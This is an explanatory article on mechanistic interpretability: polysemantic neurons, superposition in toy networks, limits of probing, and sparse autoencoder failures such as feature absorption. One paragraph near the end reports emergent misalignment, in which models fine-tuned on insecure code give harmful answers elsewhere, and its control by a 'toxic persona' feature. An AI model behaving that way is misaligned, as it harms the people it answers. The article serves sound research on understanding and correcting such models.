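# What interpretability cannot yet explain in language models: polysemantic neurons, phase transitions and the sources of hallucination

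## Features, circuits and what it means to explain a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but they do not write the rules for making predictions. The training procedure sets billions of numbers called weights, and nobody knows in any detail how the finished network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one main approach as reverse engineering, which means taking the network apart into components, forming a hypothesis about what each component does, and testing it. Under the paper's definition, people understand a network's decision-making when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs,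 or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

Three properties of language models have proved hard to explain in this way. First, many of the small units inside them, called neurons, respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The most obvious parts of the network are therefore poor parts to explain it with, and it is unclear what the units of computation are instead. Second, some abilities are absent for much of training and then appear within a short stretch of it. It is unclear why this happens suddenly and whether anyone can predict when it will. Third, models give false answers that sound confident when they could abstain, and it is unclear what inside a model causes this.

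### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and carries each list through a stack of layers. This running list is called the residual stream. The numbers the network computes for a token at a given layer are called activations. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of directions in activation space.

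A layer has two sublayers, and each adds its output to the stream instead of overwriting it. Without a rescaling step that most accounts leave out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update of the stream *h* as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for the attention heads, which move information between tokens. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. For example, in "The capital of France is", a head can move information from "France" to the last token.

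The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a longer list, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. Each entry in the longer list after the nonlinear function is one neuron's activation. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

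Each sublayer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Researchers can therefore ask what a single head or neuron contributed.

Before training, the network's weights are random, and so are its predictions. Training runs text through the network and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and compare them to see when a mechanism formed. A phase transition is a change in behaviour or internals that is abrupt relative to the length of training, or to the range of model sizes being compared. For example, a model may be unable to continue a repeated sequence at one checkpoint but able to do so a few checkpoints later.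 A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a birth date for a person who never existed. An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Neurons were a reasonable place to start because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which distinguishes them from other directions in the layer. Some of them do have a plain meaning. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven models of the open Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that track any of more than a hundred named properties. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use that word.

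Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responds to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to a fragment of "International Coven…", among many other strings. Such a neuron is easy to misinterpret. When Gurnee and colleagues ran it over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest responses were to the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects German spelling.

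The things that a single neuron can mix are called "features", though the field has no agreed definition of the term. Gurnee and colleagues use it to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. Barez and colleagues use it to mean a structure in activation space that correlates with a concept and, when altered, changes the related behaviour. A workable compromise is to call a feature any property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Most methods assume that a feature corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that its strength is the distance along that direction. There may be exceptions, such as days of the week, which appear to lie on a circle in some models.

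The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so a reading of one feature picks up some of the others. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to other pairs containing just one of its words. Each neuron also responds to a lot of unrelated text, sometimes more strongly. But the unrelated text differs from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

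This is good evidence that the network spreads one feature over several shared neurons. It does not show that the network has more features than neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*; the study did not attempt that count. They also give a simple reason not to infer superposition from mixed neurons alone. If two neurons store one feature each and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from fitting in more features than there are neurons, and how much comes from rotation or other accidents of training.

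Whichever it is, the remedy is to look for better axes than the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations using only a few units at a time from a very large set. Its units are called latents because each is only an estimate of a feature. Sharkey and colleagues cite a latent that tracked whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable more accurately than the dataset's official labels did, but they add that researchers find no such latent for many concepts of interest.

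A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out one computation. In a small model, researchers have traced a circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads find the names, and others suppress the repeated name, "John".

Two kinds of intervention test such claims. Ablation removes or overwrites a component to see how the output changes. When Gurnee and colleagues held a neuron that responds to French text at zero in a 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French rose by 8% and the loss on other text barely changed. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or fixes its strength, to push the output one way. For example, adding or subtracting one known direction makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that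 this result does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

### Six levels of claim about a feature

The claim that a model "has a feature for French" could mean several things that call for different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of meaning. Let *f* be 1 if a passage is in French and 0 if it is not, and let *h* be the activations at one layer. The French example and its figures are invented.

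- L1, representation. Some decoder, meaning any rule that guesses *f* from *h*, does better than a stated predictor that never sees *h*. If a tenth of the passages are French, the decoder has to beat a constant guess of 10% on passages it was not fitted to.
- L2, accessibility. A decoder of a stated type recovers *f* to a stated tolerance. The score is R² = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of *f*). With a tenth of the passages French, the variance is 0.09, so a linear decoder with an error of 0.0045 scores 0.95 and passes at a tolerance of 0.05. A poor score for a linear decoder does not show that the information is absent, since a nonlinear one may still recover it.
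- L3, identification. The analysis recovers the direction along which the network stores French, up to sign and scale, from samples of *h*. A direction for accented letters might pass L2 and would fail here. The builder of a toy network can compare the answer with the true direction. For a trained language model there is no answer key, and agreement between separately trained autoencoders is only indirect support.
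- L4, functional substitution. Someone replaces *h* with a reconstruction made from the French latent and its neighbours, and the model continues French passages much as it did before.
- L5, causal deployment. Ablating the feature makes French words less likely in French passages, steering with it makes them more likely in English ones, and the effect travels by the claimed route, say through later neurons that raise the scores of French words.
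- L6, mechanistic faithfulness. The account correctly predicts interventions and inputs that played no part in building it: what the later neurons do, and which word comes next, when a letter switches from French to English in mid-sentence.

An explanation that meets a higher level does not always meet the lower ones, and meeting the lower ones does not guarantee the higher. For example, a substitute can preserve a model's output while computing it differently, which meets L4 but not L6. Intervening on a direction can change behaviour without showing whether the network itself uses that direction. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, support L1 or L2, while sparse autoencoders are meant to reach L3.

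The evidence for the real French neuron is uneven. It separates French from other languages well, which is strong support for L2. The 8% rise in loss is some evidence for L5, although it does not establish how the neuron produces that effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has around 524,000 neurons against 12,000 in the smallest, ablating one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron that detects French there may matter very little on its own. The label is also approximate, since the neuron responds to French names in text that is not French. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily prove it has a single meaning, because a rare second trigger could go unnoticed among billions of tokens.

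### Information that is present and information that is used

The most common mistake in reading such results is to go from L2, "a probe can read it", to L5, "the model uses it". Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that L2 does not imply L5. They trained small sentence-encoding networks, of a type older than the transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one training set they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense was the same in every example and could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from the resulting sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs scored 80 to 83%.

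Most of that information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers began with random vectors instead, in networks trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%, still above chance. The experiment did not cover transformers, but there is reason to expect the same of them, because whatever the input or a sublayer adds to the residual stream stays there until something cancels it. Readable information also doesn't have to come from training. Shi and colleagues report a proof that suitable random one-layer networks already allow a linear readout of every "A and B" combination of their input features.

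Showing that a model uses a property requires intervening on its activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues in which they find the direction a probe uses to detect the property, remove that direction from the activations, and measure how much the model's performance changes.

Even then the probe may point to the wrong thing to remove. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder split the probe's direction into latents. One ranking ordered these by how closely they aligned with the probe, and another by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. The rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating latents that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers,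 against 6% for an equally large set that mattered only to the probe and 1% for a random set. The latents in the probe-only set mainly disturbed the probe. Someone who had relied on its accuracy would have had a working detector of truth and a largely mistaken idea of how the model arrives at its answers. (And 27% is a maximum, so most answers survived even the best-chosen ablation.)

A search that starts with probes can also miss the layers that affect a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied both probes and patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a different input, to image transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that cover the objects flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those tokens, but patching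 them no longer affected the prediction.

The distinction matters for hallucination because a model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to pick one of about fifty candidates and picked wrongly. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream still identified the correct candidate 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. Only the conversion into scores comes after that layer, so on the trials where the probe succeeded, the stream contained the correct answer in a form that did not produce the highest score. However, the probe was trained using the correct answers, and its success does not explain why the model scored the wrong candidate highest. Finding out would require changing the activations and measuring how the scores change.

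## Toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Researchers who train a small network on synthetic data can choose the features and then check directly whether the network stores more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built such a network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and it has become the standard model of superposition.

### A bottleneck with a ReLU

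Each input is a list *f* of *d* numbers, one for the value of each feature. A feature is zero with probability *S* (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *d*, and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*W* is a matrix with *m* rows and *d* columns, and Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The list *b* holds one constant, or bias, per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column *i* of *W*, written wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to lower the average of

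L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is a weight that the experimenters choose to make some features more important than others. Before the ReLU, output *i* is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

The sum in the middle is the interference. It is zero if the directions are all at right angles to each other, but at most *m* directions can be arranged that way.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of unequal importance with *m* = 2. When the features were dense (active on nearly every input), the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

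A version without the final ReLU keeps only the *m* most important features, however sparse they are. Its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)²

Representing a feature lowers the first sum, and overlapping it with others raises the second. The trade never pays once the dimensions are full. With the ReLU, on inputs where a single feature is active at value 1, the loss becomes

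Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive overlaps too. This is only guaranteed to work when one feature is active at a time. When several are active, their interference adds up and can also distort the readings of the active features. Sparsity favours overlap because it makes such inputs rare.

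### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two independent features are each 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and the network has a single dimension. Suppose it stores them in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a ReLU reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The readings are right unless both features are 1, when *h* is 0 and the decoder reports neither. Each feature's mean squared error is therefore p², its variance is p(1 − p), and

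R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

That is 0.89 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.99 at *p* = 0.01. The best linear decoder scores exactly 0.5 at every *p*, because half the variance of *h* comes from the other feature.

Storing one feature perfectly and reading the other as 0 gives a total error of *p*. Sharing gives 2*p*², so it is better when *p* is below 1/2. A fairer comparison reads the missing feature as its average, *p*, instead of 0. This lowers the first scheme's error to *p*(1 − *p*), so sharing is better only when *p* is below 1/3.

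Importance matters as well. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of sparsities, with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on both settings, the network dropped the second feature, overlapped the two, or gave the second feature the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes are sharp, because the best arrangement switches at the point where one arrangement's loss falls below another's. (These are jumps between finished networks trained on different data, and so a separate matter from abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

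*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) removes the differences in importance between features and still finds a middle regime, in which the network represents more than *m* features but fewer than *d*. The network overlaps some features and drops the rest.

Sparsity may also be a proxy for a more specific property. Shi and colleagues describe a variant of the model, with a quadratic objective, in which kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]², determines whether features share dimensions. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. Features of middling importance share dimensions when it is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, while below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

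### The pentagon in numbers

There is a limit to how far apart *d* directions in *m* dimensions can be. If they all have length 1, then

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, which contains every dot product. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to *d*, and at most *m* of them are nonzero. The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the *m* nonzero eigenvalues are equal, which makes it d²/m. Subtracting *d* for the diagonal gives the bound. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5.

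In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72° (dot product 0.309) and two others at 144° (−0.809). The squared dot products sum to 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 for all five, so the pentagon meets the bound. Placing four directions along the positive and negative axes and the fifth along one of those four would give 8.

When one feature is active at value 1 and there is no bias, a linear readout along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, for a squared error of 1.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and cuts the error to 0.19. Stretching the directions to a squared length of 1.45 and setting the biases to −0.45 removes the remaining error, so the active feature reads exactly 1 and the others 0. But the bias also shrinks weaker signals, so a feature with value 0.5 reads 0.28.

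Interference can be much worse when two features are active. In the earlier example with unit directions and no bias, if the two active features are not neighbours, each reads 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. Choosing the feature with the strongest reading would therefore pick one that is absent.

Elhage and colleagues also define a feature's share of a dimension as |wᵢ|² divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the directions onto wᵢ. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the tidy shapes are partly peculiar to their model, and some evidence supports this. The quadratic variant tends to form one large block of overlapping features instead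 of the small shapes the ReLU model forms, and correlated features can form clusters and rings.

### How much width a decoder needs

The pentagon's error depends on the decoder as well as the storage directions. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally around zero, a linear readout along the storage directions has a total error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature. Choosing the readout weights separately can reduce this to d − m = 3 times that variance, the minimum for any linear readout.

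A network can store more features when its inputs are sparse. Suppose at most *k* of the *d* features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map can recover every such input, to a fixed accuracy, only if the width grows nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each input needs a width that grows only as *k* times a logarithmic factor. In both cases, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the width, as long as few are active together.

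If three feature directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, a ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly. But the three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same *h* as an empty input, and no decoder can distinguish the two inputs from *h*.

### Storing a feature and computing one

The network described so far only has to reproduce its input. A layer in a language model also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "this is the surname of a French politician" from "surname", "French" and "politician". Elhage and colleagues tested a simple case, computing the absolute value of each feature. Computing each one separately takes two neurons per feature, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). When the features were sparse, the trained networks used the same neurons for several features and still computed the values approximately.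 *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that set-ups like this are mainly about representation and involve largely trivial computation.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing many new features takes far more neurons than storing them. In their main problem, a network receives yes-or-no features, few of them active, and must compute whether both features are present in each of *N* pairs. Storing the *N* results takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *N*, while computing them takes at least on the order of √(*N* log *N*) neurons.

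The argument counts the possible settings of the weights. One architecture must be able to answer the *N* questions in any order, depending on its weights. There are N! orders, so the weights must carry about N log N bits. A network with *n* neurons and a fixed number of layers has about n² weights, and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, so n² must be at least about N log N. This means *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that needs only about √N · log N neurons, so the bound is nearly tight. For a million outputs, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons, whereas log N is only 20.

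The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle any such list, but a single fixed task can need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues' construction, which Shi and colleagues review, handles the fixed task of every possible pair with a width of only about √d, up to logarithmic factors, when the *d* inputs are themselves in superposition. Such formulas can be useless at practical sizes. In the same work by Hänni and colleagues, the bound for inputs that each have their own neuron grows as log⁸ d, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

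A construction also does not show that training would find it. In 2025 Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example of training doing so. Their network had 50 neurons and had to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Computing 50 of these perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, and the trained network did better. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. A connection carried the inputs around the neurons and mixed them slightly, so the network was really learning

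y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where *M* is the mixing matrix. With *M* set to zero the advantage disappeared, and a network trained with mixing lost it when they continued training without. Larger random mixing gave a larger advantage, up to a point. This is good evidence that the low loss came from fitting the mixing term. They did not fully explain how the network did that, though, and a hand-built solution derived from *M* reproduced only part of the gain.

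*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the connection and trained the network on the clean task. (Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers.) Under squared error, the network again handled only half the features. Under the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. When the researchers copied one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. The outputs were too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 where 1 would be correct.

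So training can produce shared computation in this network, but only with some loss functions. Squared error did not produce it here, although it was enough to produce shared storage in the original toy model. Language models are trained with a loss based on the probability they assign to the next token, and neither experiment used that loss.

### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

Rotation, the rival explanation from the previous section, is possible in the toy model. The model applies no nonlinear function to its *m* hidden numbers, so rotating all the feature directions together leaves every output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also tested a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, as in an MLP, with ten features and five neurons. The best networks gave each stored feature its own neuron when features were active at least half the time. When features were active less than about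 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic.

According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues found that two features can share a neuron even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights sometimes pushed both features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty favouring sparse activations then kept them there. This effect is called incidental polysemanticity. Researchers cannot distinguish it from superposition just by listing what activates a neuron, because both can produce the same list.

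Lists of the texts that most strongly activate a neuron are also weak evidence for another reason. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the top texts for a randomly chosen direction look coherent about as often as those for a trained neuron.

Correlations between features may help show whether neurons are polysemantic because the network is short of dimensions or because of chance at initialisation. In the toy model, features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, while features that occur together tend to be at right angles if there is room and in similar directions if there isn't. If a shortage of dimensions is the cause, a neuron should therefore tend to combine features that rarely appear in the same text. There would be less reason to expect a pattern if the cause were chance.

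### Tests closer to real models

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced polysemantic neurons in a network that processes real text. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only the eight most active could fire at each token. These neurons were fairly easy to interpret. After a language model wrote a description of each neuron, it could pick out new examples that activate the neuron with 87% accuracy (chance is 50%). The same test gave 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

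Next they trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the input-output behaviour of one sparse layer. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised error of about 8%. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activity of the dense neurons over the inputs that activated it, and found that about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", certain words after "together" and time expressions after "upon".

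The figure of 150 adds little, since assigning each of 8,192 neurons to 20 of 1,024 places puts an average of 160 in each place. The concentration on 20 neurons, which a random baseline did not show, is more informative. So is the finding that a dense neuron's weights resembled the weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 against 0.15 for a shuffled control. Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that often fire together map to similar sets of dense neurons, but their measure would tend to show this anyway, because averages over largely the same inputs are similar.

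In the experiment, compressing a wide sparse layer into a narrow one produced neurons that mix features, and the mixtures had a structure. This does not show that ordinary models get their polysemantic neurons the same way, since they have no sparse layer to copy. An ordinary model used as a control had 8,192 neurons per layer, as many as the sparse one, but scored only 67% on the description test. Either that model still had more features than neurons, or something other than a shortage of neurons was mixing them. The results also come from a single layer of a very small model.

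The evidence for larger models is less direct. Random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so if overlap limits a model, its loss might fall in proportion to 1/*m* as it gets wider. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) found that loss in open language models fell roughly as 1/*m* to the power 0.91, which is close to the prediction. However, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature and measured overlap only in the final matrix that scores tokens, so the result provides little evidence about the intermediate layers. A matching exponent also doesn't show that overlap causes the loss.

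Superposition might also help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after such training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the effect more strongly than any other and could be used to predict whether a model would become misaligned in this way. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

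Overlap between features could be one reason misalignment spreads. If training adds an amount *c* along a direction *a*, the reading along another direction *b* changes by c(a · b), even if the training examples have nothing to do with *b*. Training on insecure code could then strengthen a toxic feature simply because the two directions are close. Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with this but do not test it, since a toxic feature could control the behaviour without overlapping other features. A partial test would be to remove the training examples whose features lie nearest to the toxic ones and check whether misalignment falls more than when the same number of examples are removed at random. Even a clear fall would be ambiguous, because those examples may simply have the most toxic content.

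Measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out. These are known in toy models but not in trained language models, which limits all these tests. The toy results show that sparse features and a narrow layer can be enough to make overlap the best solution, and that training can find it. It is still a hypothesis that overlap is the main reason for polysemantic neurons in large models. Testing it would require recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions, and showing that the model uses them.

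## Sparse autoencoders trained on language models

Since 2023, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has been the main tool for estimating a language model's features from its activations. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let *h* be the activations for one token at one layer, a list of *m* numbers. The original kind of SAE computes

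z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which gives each latent an activation of zero or more. There are often 16 to 64 times as many latents as entries in *h*. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training lowers the average of

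|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with activity, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Researchers hope that the loss is lowest when the autoencoder rebuilds *h* from the directions in which the model stores its features, but nothing in the loss guarantees this.

The L1 penalty also has a side effect. Suppose one latent with a direction of length 1 is the right description of an activation of size *a*. The loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the SAE reports every active latent as weaker than it is. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations:

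z = TopK_k(ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc))

A TopK sparse autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest latent activations for each token. The researcher chooses *k* directly, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations.

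Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues trained the first SAEs in 2023, on small transformers. These SAEs had latents for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Larger ones followed within about a year. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The main difficulty for Gao and colleagues was dead latents, which stop firing during training and so learn nothing more. Up to 90% of the latents in a wide SAE could die, and changes to the loss and the starting weights cut this to 7%. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were live.

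Coverage was incomplete even at that size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) points out that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The number of latents also doesn't show how many features a model has. Google's Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, came with a warning that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features.

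### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

With synthetic data, researchers can test directly whether an SAE finds the right directions (level L3 in the scheme of Shi and colleagues). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of them active.

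When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 (a cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible. In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as is likely in real text. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the directions they found belonged to the most common features.

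The synthetic features were independent of each other, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be harder on more realistic data, and in one clear case it is.

### Absorption

Some features imply others. For example, any token that is the word "short" also starts with the letter S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that in such cases the L1 penalty favours solutions where the latent for the general feature fails to activate on some examples of that feature.

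Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · h)

z₂ = ReLU(f₂ · h)

ĥ = z₁f₁ + z₂(f₂ + δf₁)

For the word "sand", h = f₁. The latents are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the reconstruction is f₁, which is correct. For "short", h = f₁ + f₂. The latents are z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is correct for any value of δ.

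The expected penalty does depend on δ. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, the penalty (leaving out the factor λ) is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₀ = 0.3 and p₁₁ = 0.1, it falls from 0.5 at δ = 0 to 0.4 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the parent latent z₁, "starts with S", still fires on "sand" but is zero for "short". The reconstruction error does not reveal this failure.

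In this construction the second decoder direction grows to a length of √(1 + δ²), but many SAEs fix every direction at length 1. With that restriction, z₂ has to rise to √2 at δ = 1, and the penalty becomes 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.44. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its *k* places for another latent, and Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs.

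The proof compares settings of the weights but does not show that training reaches the bad ones. To test this, the researchers trained an SAE with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. It learned full absorption when one feature could occur only alongside another. Absorption became partial when the strength of the parent feature varied somewhat. The parent latent's activation was then 0.22 where it should have been 1.00, and it fell to zero when the parent feature was somewhat weaker than usual.

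They found the same thing in a language model. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE, at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its detections are right with how many of the S tokens it catches, is 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", and a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. However, the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction to the residual stream.

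Chanin and colleagues then tested which latent the model relied on to name the first letter of "short". Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the spelling information for this word.

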